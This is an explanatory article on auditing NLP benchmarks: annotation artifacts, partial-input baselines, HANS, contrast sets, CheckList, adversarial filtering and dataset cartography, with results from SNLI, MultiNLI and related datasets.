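# Benchmark auditing in NLP: dataset cartography, underspecification and why evaluation results mislead

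## What a benchmark score claims, and what it means to audit one

Benchmark auditing means checking whether the tests researchers give AI models support the conclusions people draw from the scores. Its best-known early cases come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The scores also matter outside research. Developers quote them when they release a model, and Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, note that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

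A benchmark consists of items, which are individual questions or tasks. Each item has a gold label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and the gold labels together make up the answer key. A metric turns a model's answers into a number; the simplest is accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right. Many benchmarks also have a training split, from which models learn, and a test split, which developers keep out of training. A leaderboard ranks the models by score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this arrangement to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, needed a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. Entrants built their systems on public data and were scored on data that the systems had never processed.

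Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a benchmark from its task. The task is a skill, such as answering questions about a passage, and the benchmark is one attempt to test that skill with a particular kind of text, set of items and metric. They add that no general method can prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of a skill therefore has to justify doing so.

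### An example: natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels for how they relate. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so its label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so its label is contradiction.

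These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave about 2,500 online workers for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each worker saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote one new sentence for each label. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 in the test split. Four more workers then labeled about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test split, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. All five votes agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority. A single annotator's label matched the gold label 89% of the time, so a model that scores 90% on SNLI matches the gold labels about as often as the annotators whose votes determined them.

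Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. If one sentence reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic, they contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral otherwise. Bowman and colleagues settled most such cases by using the photograph captions to tie both sentences to one scene, but as a result the corpus contains only descriptions of visible scenes.

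Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, objected that captions rarely involve time, belief or obligation. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government documents. The training split covers only five of the genres. The "matched" half of the test set uses those five, and the "mismatched" half uses the other five.

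Benchmark audits distinguish in-distribution test data, which come from the same source as the training data, from out-of-distribution test data, which come from an independent collection. After training on MultiNLI, ESIM, a model close to the best of its day, scored 72.3% on the matched half of the test data and 72.1% on the mismatched half, where the genres were new to it. The same trained model scored only 60.7% on SNLI's test split, where ESIM reached 86.7% after training on SNLI. This drop has more than one possible cause. One group of workers wrote the hypotheses for both halves of MultiNLI, while other people on another platform wrote SNLI's. SNLI also uses captions, a genre that MultiNLI lacks. Still, the results show that a model's out-of-distribution score depends heavily on what is new about the test data.

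### Six premises between a score and an ability

Suppose model M scores 90% on test T and someone concludes that M has ability A. That conclusion needs at least six premises, so the score alone does not establish it.

1. A right answer requires the ability. This fails when items contain annotation artifacts, patterns that the making of a dataset leaves behind and that let a model guess the gold label without doing the task.
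2. Models with equal scores behave equally elsewhere. This fails under underspecification, when one training pipeline can produce many models that tie on the test and differ on other inputs.
3. Each item has exactly one correct answer, and the answer key gives it. This fails when annotators make mistakes, when the wording leaves the answer open, or when competent readers simply disagree.
4. The model has not had the items in its training data. This fails through contamination, which is common for models that learn from text gathered across the web.
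5. The score, or the gap between two scores, is larger than chance would produce. This fails on small tests: with 100 independent items, a model whose long-run accuracy is 90% will commonly score anywhere from 84% to 96%.
6. The items represent the ability that the claim names. This fails when a narrow test carries a broad name, as when a score on image captions becomes a score for "language understanding".

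Bowman and Dahl include much of this in their criteria for a good benchmark, which call for a valid test of the task, reliable labels and enough statistical power to detect real differences. They also want a benchmark to discourage socially biased models. This last criterion concerns a benchmark's effect on the field, and a benchmark could fail it even if every claim about ability held.

How many of the premises a person needs depends on how much the person wants to conclude. Freiesleben and Zezulka start from the smallest step. The score is an average over the n items of the test, which they write as an error,

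R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the gold label, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch (0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, if the metric is accuracy). The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over all the items that the same source could ever supply. The first is a good estimate of the second if the test data are independent of the model, if the items are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. So a score of 90% on SNLI can support the claim that the model would get about 90% on further pairs written by similar workers from similar captions.

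The claim that a model would score about the same on more items like these can hold even if the benchmark is flawed. An annotation artifact doesn't make it false, because the further pairs would contain the same artifact. Nor do wrong gold labels, provided that the further pairs have wrong labels at the same rate. A high in-distribution score therefore cannot reveal either fault. Problems start when the score is taken to show that the model has an ability.

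Benchmark scores can also be good evidence of which model is better even when they are poor evidence of how often a model will be right on new data. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019 by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same.

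Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why more items of the same kind do not help with the larger claim. Every emerald examined so far fits the description "green". It also fits "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to things examined later if they are blue. The two descriptions differ only in the color they predict for emeralds examined after that date. Similarly, a run of right answers on a legal test fits "general legal reasoning" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. Only items on which the two descriptions predict different results can distinguish them.

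When a premise fails, the score no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, a model that could have exploited an artifact may still have the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Artifacts and contamination tend to raise scores, while a wrong answer key marks correct answers as errors and lowers the scores of the strongest models. An auditor who finds both kinds of problem in one benchmark can't tell whether the published scores are too high or too low without measuring their effects.

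### What counts as a benchmark audit

A benchmark audit examines the benchmark itself (its items, answer key, grading and use) to see whether its scores support the claims people make from them. An ordinary evaluation uses a benchmark to test a model, whereas an audit tests the benchmark, often by running models on it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses from SNLI, and it still got about 67% of the labels right. This result shows that many of SNLI's labels can be predicted without the premises.

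Documenting a dataset is different from auditing it, and is mostly the job of the dataset's makers. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components, explaining why the makers built it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they recommend. A datasheet gives an auditor claims to check, but it could be complete and honest even if a tenth of the dataset's gold labels were wrong.

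Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply the word "audit" to companies. In their sense, outside experts with access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. Such an audit covers a company's internal use of its models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A benchmark auditor can often work from public files alone. The two kinds of audit overlap when a company offers benchmark scores as part of its evidence.

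Testing a deployed product is also separate from auditing a benchmark. Reynolds recounts that vendors advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or citations, because of how the tools were built. A later study of the tools measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries, a figure that no audit of a benchmark for the underlying model would have produced.

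Benchmark audits work at three levels. An item audit checks whether each question is answerable, has the right gold label and is graded fairly. It produces a list of bad items, which others can remove before recomputing the scores.

An audit of whole benchmarks compares them with a standard of good practice. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two authors reviewed each benchmark and gave it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. Most of the benchmarks neither reported the statistical significance of their results nor made those results easy to replicate. Eriksson and colleagues counted only four of the 24 that supplied replication scripts. *BetterBench* left out properties that depend on context or that an outsider cannot easily verify, including whether developers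 can raise a score without improving the ability being tested. A benchmark can therefore do well on the 46 criteria and still fail the first of the six premises.

Audits of reporting examine what people publish about benchmarks and scores. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) coded several hundred papers that introduce language-model benchmarks. They recorded a comparison between models and human performance in 146 cases and no comparison in 305. Eriksson and colleagues cite an October 2024 study which found that developers had reported on the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models. When such information is missing, a score may still be correct, but readers cannot check a premise on which it depends.

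Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the broadest survey of the criticism. They gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sort the complaints into nine categories, several of which match the premises above: poor data collection and annotation, weak construct validity (tests that do not measure what their makers claim), and gaming, which includes contamination. In one of their cases, a model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, largely by recognizing the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition.

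Eriksson and colleagues also describe why such faults last. Companies use high scores as marketing. Benchmarks become standard through citation, with little scrutiny, and researchers then have to report results on them to get published. Models also improve so fast that they reach the top scores on many tests before anyone has examined those tests closely. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot be the main basis for the safety assurances that policy makers want, and they call for standard methods of judging which benchmarks deserve trust. They found papers by starting from well-known critiques and following the citations, so their review is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often each problem occurs.

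### From sentence pairs to agent tasks

Around 2018 an auditor could understand a benchmark item by reading it. An SNLI item is two sentences and a label, and a few researchers could find flaws across half a million of them with word counts and a simple classifier. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, shifted attention from bad items to inflated claims, and by 2024 checklists such as BetterBench covered whole benchmarks. Meanwhile, items became more complex. In a benchmark for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, a task consists of an instruction, a reference solution, a grading script and a computing environment. These parts can conflict even when each looks fine alone. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, found a task whose instructions required the agent to write each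 drug as a chemical formula string, while the grading script searched for the drugs' names. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, attribute part of this to specialists who write tasks but leave out details that seem obvious to them, which general annotators cannot supply. Both teams therefore used AI models for the inspection, and Wang and colleagues covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks.

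An audit is also a measurement, and like a benchmark it can be wrong without any obvious sign. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which tested whether editing the items changed the scores. One edit was meant to change the style of the answer labels. Their scoring code built its own prompts and ignored this change, so on two of the benchmarks every item with this edit reached the model unchanged. Readers would have taken the identical scores as evidence of stability.

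## Annotation artifacts: how models get right answers without doing the task

Annotation artifacts are patterns that let a model guess gold labels without doing the task. They can be as simple as a single word, such as "nobody" in SNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) counted 52 uses of the word, all in hypotheses labeled contradiction. An entailed sentence can contain "nobody" too, but the workers who wrote SNLI hardly ever put it in one.

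An artifact is a fault in how a dataset's items are distributed, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that every item contributing to it may have the right label. A careful reader can find a wrong label by reading the item it belongs to, but reading items one at a time won't reveal an artifact.

A shortcut is a model's use of an artifact in a dataset. A dataset can be full of artifacts that a particular model doesn't use.

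### How crowd workers create artifacts

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that SNLI's workers developed habits for writing their three sentences quickly, and they looked for traces of those habits in the words that go with each label. Their measure was pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is zero when a word is equally common under every label and rises as the word concentrates in one. They smoothed the counts heavily, so that a word with only a few uses could not top the list.

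To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" signal entailment. For a neutral sentence, they added something the caption left open, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a purpose. For a contradiction, they used a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many captions are about dogs. Length is a clue too, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

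The examples in the annotators' instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The entailed example, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words most typical of that label, and the neutral example ends by stating a purpose. But no single habit explains much of the dataset. Even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, so banning a short list of them would leave most artifacts in place.

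### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline measures many artifacts at once. The auditor trains a new model on only one part of each training item, usually the hypothesis in NLI, and tests it on the same part of each test item. An NLI label describes the relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

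The classifier that got 67% of SNLI right for Gururangan and colleagues counted only words and pairs of neighboring words. On MultiNLI it scored about 53%. The most common label would have scored 34% to 35% on either dataset. At about the same time, Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets, with these results:

| Dataset | How its makers produced it | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
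|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote hypotheses | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | People wrote hypotheses | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SciTail | People labeled ready-made pairs | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | People labeled ready-made pairs | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| ADD-1 | People labeled ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | People labeled ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | People labeled ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
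| SPR | Software converted another dataset | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | Software converted another dataset | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| DPR | Software converted another dataset | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The largest relative gains came on datasets where people wrote the hypotheses, but automatic conversion did not prevent gains. On SPR, the baseline beat the best published result, 80.6%, for a model given both sentences.

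The clues differed between datasets. FN+ contains many ungrammatical sentences because its makers swapped words automatically. Among hypotheses that the baseline labeled correctly, only 20% of 50 non-entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 entailed ones. In SPR, however, the baseline correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which is knowledge about the world. Poliak and colleagues don't regard using such knowledge as strictly wrong, but these items don't test inference from a premise. An auditor who finds a high baseline therefore still has to check which clues the model used.

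Gururangan and colleagues also used their baseline to split each test set into "easy" items, which it got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They then tested three strong models trained on both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but hard items may be harder for other reasons. For example, wrong gold labels are probably more common among the items the baseline missed, and even a model that ignored every artifact would lose points on those.

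### Does a high baseline show that models skip the task?

A model given only the hypothesis scores about 70% on SNLI, which shows that the dataset contains artifacts. People often argued from this that models scoring 90% are not doing inference, but the baseline can't show that those models use the artifacts, because it is a different model with different training. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. A person who never sees the premises has to learn the clues in the hypotheses, while one who sees them may learn the task.

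To test this, they took items whose label a simpler model had guessed, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One SNLI hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl was walking an ox in a green field, so the label was contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that relies only on the hypothesis would still answer contradiction, which is now wrong.

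Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 items, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. They had trained RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on the ordinary data. It got 76% to 90% right for five of the six possible label changes in SNLI, 42% for the sixth, neutral to entailment, and about 75% on the related dataset. A model that only counted words and short phrases scored 16% on the SNLI edits, so the edits had not simply introduced new giveaway words. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise, even on items selected for their artifacts. But it failed on roughly a quarter of the edits, so it may still have used shortcuts on some items.

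If a model's accuracy drops when the premise is deleted at test time, that may not show that the model avoids artifacts. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) ran this test on MultiNLI, and the accuracy of RoBERTa and two similar models fell to about 35%, roughly what always guessing the most common label would score. The paper took this to mean that the models had not exploited the artifacts. But the models had always seen two sentences in training, so the drop could mean that they needed the premise, or only that the input was unlike anything they had trained on. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) rejects this kind of test for that reason.

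To test whether models use the premise, researchers took the items a model had labeled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen item, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Two unrelated sentences should almost always be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should usually change its answer. On RTE, a small NLI dataset with few hypothesis clues, models changed their answers 97% to 100% of the time. On MultiNLI, they did so 47% to 82% of the time. Reading comprehension models changed their answers more than 95% of the time, even though partial-input baselines on their datasets were very high. Whether models take the shortcut therefore depends on the dataset, and the baseline score is a poor guide to whether they do.

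This is compatible with Srikanth and Rudinger's results on SNLI. Elazar and colleagues had to leave SNLI out because, when they paired its sentences at random, neutral was the right label for only 70% of the 50 pairs they checked. So many captions mention "a man" or "a person" that random sentences often seem to describe the same person. On the available evidence, it is not generally true that NLI models ignore the premise, but many models trained on MultiNLI keep their answer on a fifth or more of the items when the premise becomes irrelevant.

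Accuracy on ordinary test data can reveal little about whether a model uses the premise. T5-large, a model from Google, changed its answer on 71.5% of the swapped MultiNLI items. After Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs labeled neutral to its training data, that figure rose to 99.7%, but its accuracy on the ordinary test data stayed at 89.3%. With GPT-3, which learned from examples in its prompt, three sets of MultiNLI examples raised accuracy but lowered the share of changed answers from 92.9% to 62.0%.

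### Artifacts that a baseline misses

A low partial-input baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this with an artificial dataset, adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Other combinations worked the same way, so that each code word appeared equally often with every label. A model that sees only one sentence therefore learns nothing about the label from its code word, but a model that sees both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

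Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had missed. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". A reader would see no contradiction between the two, but in the most similar training items people are smiling at a camera.

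SICK is probably a naturally occurring example of a dataset with an artifact that a one-sentence baseline can't detect. The baseline of Poliak and colleagues failed on it, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and the number of words shared by the two sentences were highly predictive of its labels. A model that receives only one sentence can't tell which words the two share.

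In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS to test for such shortcuts. They suspected that models label a pair entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data this rule is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261, so a model would do better by learning it. HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from templates, in which the hypothesis always reuses words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them.

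A model that follows the rule that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words will wrongly conclude that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge". BERT, then among the best models, scored 84% on MultiNLI and 0% on pairs of this type. All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested mostly scored below 10% on pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, although guessing would have given 50%. The test items were fair, since linguists got 97% right and online workers 76%. The workers did about equally well on both labels, so they were not following the rule.

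The HANS result is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a partial-input baseline, because it comes from the full model and the errors are the ones the rule predicts. It applies to particular trained models, though, and later work found that HANS scores vary widely between training runs that differ only in random seed.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. Other work had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. But when they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT could fail on those types in a new way. After training on many passive premises that did not entail their hypothesis, it got 0% on passive premises that did. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

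### Contrast sets and CheckList

McCoy and colleagues had to guess the shortcut before they could test for it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that doesn't depend on such a guess. Experts, ideally the makers of the dataset, slightly change a test item, usually so that the right answer changes. The edited versions form a contrast set around the original. In one dataset, models judge whether a statement supports a claim. The statement that school uniforms emphasize economic divisions opposes the claim that uniforms should be worn at school. If the editor changes "worn" to "banned", the same statement supports the claim. The edit leaves most of the clues in the original wording, so a model that depends on them will get one of the two versions wrong.

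Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, usually taking one to three minutes per item. Model scores fell on all ten. The drop was from 79.9 to 54.2 on DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers in a passage, but only from 90.3 to 85.7 on the dataset with the uniforms. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited items were not much harder for people.

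They also reported consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. Low consistency isn't always a sign of a shortcut, because a model that is right 80% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get both items of a pair right only 64% of the time. But one parser, a model that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, clearly did use a shortcut. It had to decide whether a phrase such as "with great urgency" belongs to the verb or to the noun before it, and it was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits. Scattered errors would have produced a consistency of about 30%, but the actual figure was 17.3% because the parser mostly chose the same attachment whatever the phrase contained.

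CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software testing, starts from a list of abilities instead of from existing items. The tester draws up a table with abilities such as negation, names and word order as rows, and three types of test as columns:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food."
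- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. Replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether the tweet counts as positive.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect is known. Adding "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive.

CheckList uses templates to turn each test idea into hundreds of items. Commercial sentiment detection products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Such tests locate specific faults that an average score hides, but the failure rates don't estimate how often the products fail on ordinary text, since the testers chose the sentences to expose weaknesses. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

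Gardner and colleagues state that tests like these can only provide evidence against a model, because a model that passes may still rely on a shortcut that nobody thought to test. The premise swaps of Elazar and colleagues have the same limitation. A model that only counted shared words would pass them easily, because random sentences share few words, but it would fail HANS.

### Filtering the artifacts out

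Some researchers have tried to remove artifacts from the data. The best-known method is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of commonsense puzzles and which later served as a comparison for other ways of selecting training data. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out the theory and applied it to SNLI. It works as follows:

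1. Train a language model on a small sample of the data, then use it to turn every other item into a list of numbers, its features.
2. Split the items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on the features of one part and have it predict the labels of the rest.
3. Give each item a predictability score, p(i) = (correct predictions for item i) / (all predictions for item i).
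4. Remove the items with the highest scores, and repeat from step 2 until few predictable items remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

If a simple classifier keeps getting an item right, the item probably contains an artifact, so the filter removes it without anyone having to identify the artifact. On SNLI, the filter kept 182,000 of about 550,000 training items, and the best model's accuracy fell from 92% to about 62%, while human performance stayed high.

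There is good reason to doubt that the remaining items are free of artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues had already tried removing the easy items from their data. Deleting the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so it becomes a clue to those labels. Deletion also removes legitimate lessons, such as that a dog is an animal, because a predictable item may simply be easy. Items with wrong gold labels are hard to predict, so this kind of filter tends to keep them.

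Gardner and colleagues object to using any model to select a benchmark's items, because the resulting benchmark reflects that model's particular weaknesses. SWAG, an earlier filtered benchmark, supports their objection. Its makers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones. Feng and colleagues recount that BERT then solved SWAG easily with the full input.

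The main reply to these objections is that filtering seems to help models on other data. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the filtered items, on all of SNLI, and on a random subset the same size as the filtered one. On the three kinds of HANS pairs where the word-overlap rules fail, the model trained on filtered data had accuracies of 94%, 46% and 39%, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% for all of SNLI and lower scores for the random subset. On other tests the differences were small and sometimes went the other way. So filtering probably does remove some harmful patterns from training data. It is harder to defend as a way of making a test set, because a drop from 92% to 62% is partly due to choosing items that a similar model found difficult.

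### Multiple-choice tests for language models

The same problem affects multiple-choice tests, where the partial input is the list of answer choices without the question. An early case was the Story Cloze task, in which a model picks the better of two endings for a short story. Poliak and colleagues recount that in 2017 a simple classifier reached the best published result without using the story. It relied on writing style, which differs between the right and wrong endings people write.

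A choices-only score is harder to interpret for current language models than for the baselines of 2018, which learned their clues from the benchmark's own training split. A large language model usually gets no such training. If it scores well above 25% on four-choice items without the questions, it may have learned general habits of test writers, such as wording the right answer more carefully than the others. It may also have seen the items in its training data or inferred the question from the choices. Only the first of these explanations involves an artifact in the usual sense. A low score is also ambiguous, as it was when researchers deleted the premises from MultiNLI, because a list of answers without a question is an odd input that the model may handle badly.

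BenchMarker, presented at the NLP conference ACL in 2026, audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that earlier repairs had added new flaws. Anyone who repairs a benchmark therefore has to audit the new version.

Artifacts sometimes occur alongside other faults in the same benchmark. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026) used human annotators and five language models, ranging from GPT-3 to o1, to audit three popular tests of social reasoning: SocialIQa, FauxPas-EAI and ToMi. They found duplicated items, ambiguous wording and implausible answers. An implausible wrong answer works like an artifact, because a model can rule it out without the story, while ambiguous wording can lower a capable model's score. When the team retested the models on cleaned subsets, scores often rose, but the team attributes many of the gains to chance effects of wording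 rather than better reasoning. Slightly rephrasing the items, or changing whether the model received the context, also had large effects. All five models are well behind those of late 2026, so these results are better evidence about the three benchmarks than about what current models can do.

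## Dataset cartography: sorting examples by how a model learns them

AFLite deletes examples that are too predictable. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to sort examples without discarding any. It plots each training example on a data map using training dynamics, meaning how a model's predictions on that example change during training. SNLI has far more training examples than anyone can check by hand, and a data map can help an auditor choose which to read first.

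### How to make a data map

Models usually train on a dataset in several passes, called epochs. Making a data map takes four steps:

1. Train a model on the dataset in the usual way.
2. At the end of each epoch, record the probability that the model gives to each example's gold label.
3. For each example, compute the mean of these probabilities, which is its confidence, and their standard deviation, which is its variability.
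4. Plot each example as a point, with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis.

For an example i with input xᵢ and gold label yᵢ, and a model that trains for E epochs, the formulas are

confidence: μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

variability: σᵢ = √[ (1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)² ]

where pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability of the gold label at the end of epoch e. Swayamdipta and colleagues also record correctness, the share of epochs in which the gold label has the highest probability of all the labels. Here are three invented examples from a dataset with three labels:

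| Example | Gold-label probability after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.958 | 0.032 | 5 of 5 | Easy to learn |
| B | 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0 of 5 | Hard to learn |
| C | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 3 of 5 | Ambiguous |

For C, the probabilities add up to 2.7, so the mean is 0.54. The squared distances from that mean add up to 0.372. Dividing by five gives 0.0744, and the square root of that is 0.27.

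Easy-to-learn examples are at the top left of the map, hard-to-learn examples at the bottom left, and ambiguous examples on the right. The points form a bell-shaped curve lying on its side, partly because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits an example's variability to at most √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is its confidence. This limit is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 and falls to 0.20 at a confidence of 0.958.

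Confidence measures the probability the model gives the gold label, so it is low for example B even though the model is almost certain of another label. *SOI Matters* (2025), which uses data maps to compare several ways of training a model, describes confidence as the average of the model's highest probability, whichever label receives it. In a dataset with two labels, that definition would give B a confidence of 0.966 and put it among the easy examples. Anyone using a data map to find mislabeled examples therefore needs to know which definition it uses.

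Building a map takes little more computation than training the model once. The map changes only moderately when training uses a different random seed. On WinoGrande, the average correlation between five runs was at least 0.75 for both measures.

### Training on one region at a time

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped SNLI, MultiNLI, WinoGrande and QNLI with RoBERTa-large. In WinoGrande, the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options, such as "roses" or "carnations". In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In each dataset, most examples were easy to learn.

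The researchers then trained new models on a third of each dataset. They chose the third at random, by lowest confidence (hard-to-learn examples), or by highest variability (ambiguous examples). They tested each model on ordinary test data and on an out-of-distribution test: an older set of puzzles for WinoGrande, hand-written sentence pairs for the two NLI datasets, and passages with distracting sentences added for QNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent.

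| Dataset | Test data | All examples | Random third | Hard third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | In-distribution | 79.7 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| WinoGrande | Out-of-distribution | 86.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| SNLI | In-distribution | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| SNLI | Out-of-distribution | 61.8 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| MultiNLI | In-distribution (matched) | 90.2 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
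| MultiNLI | Out-of-distribution | 65.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| QNLI | In-distribution | 93.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
| QNLI | Out-of-distribution | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

WinoGrande's in-distribution scores are the lower ones because its makers had filtered its evaluation items with AFLite, which made them unusually difficult.

On all four datasets, training on the ambiguous third gave better out-of-distribution accuracy than training on the whole dataset, with little or no loss in distribution. Some of these gains are not convincing on their own. There are only 424 older puzzles, so the improvement from 86.0% to 87.6% amounts to about seven more correct answers, which could be chance. The figures for SNLI and MultiNLI are each the best of three runs. The QNLI result is stronger, with a gain of 2.2 points on a test of more than 5,000 items. The best evidence is probably that all four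 differences go the same way.

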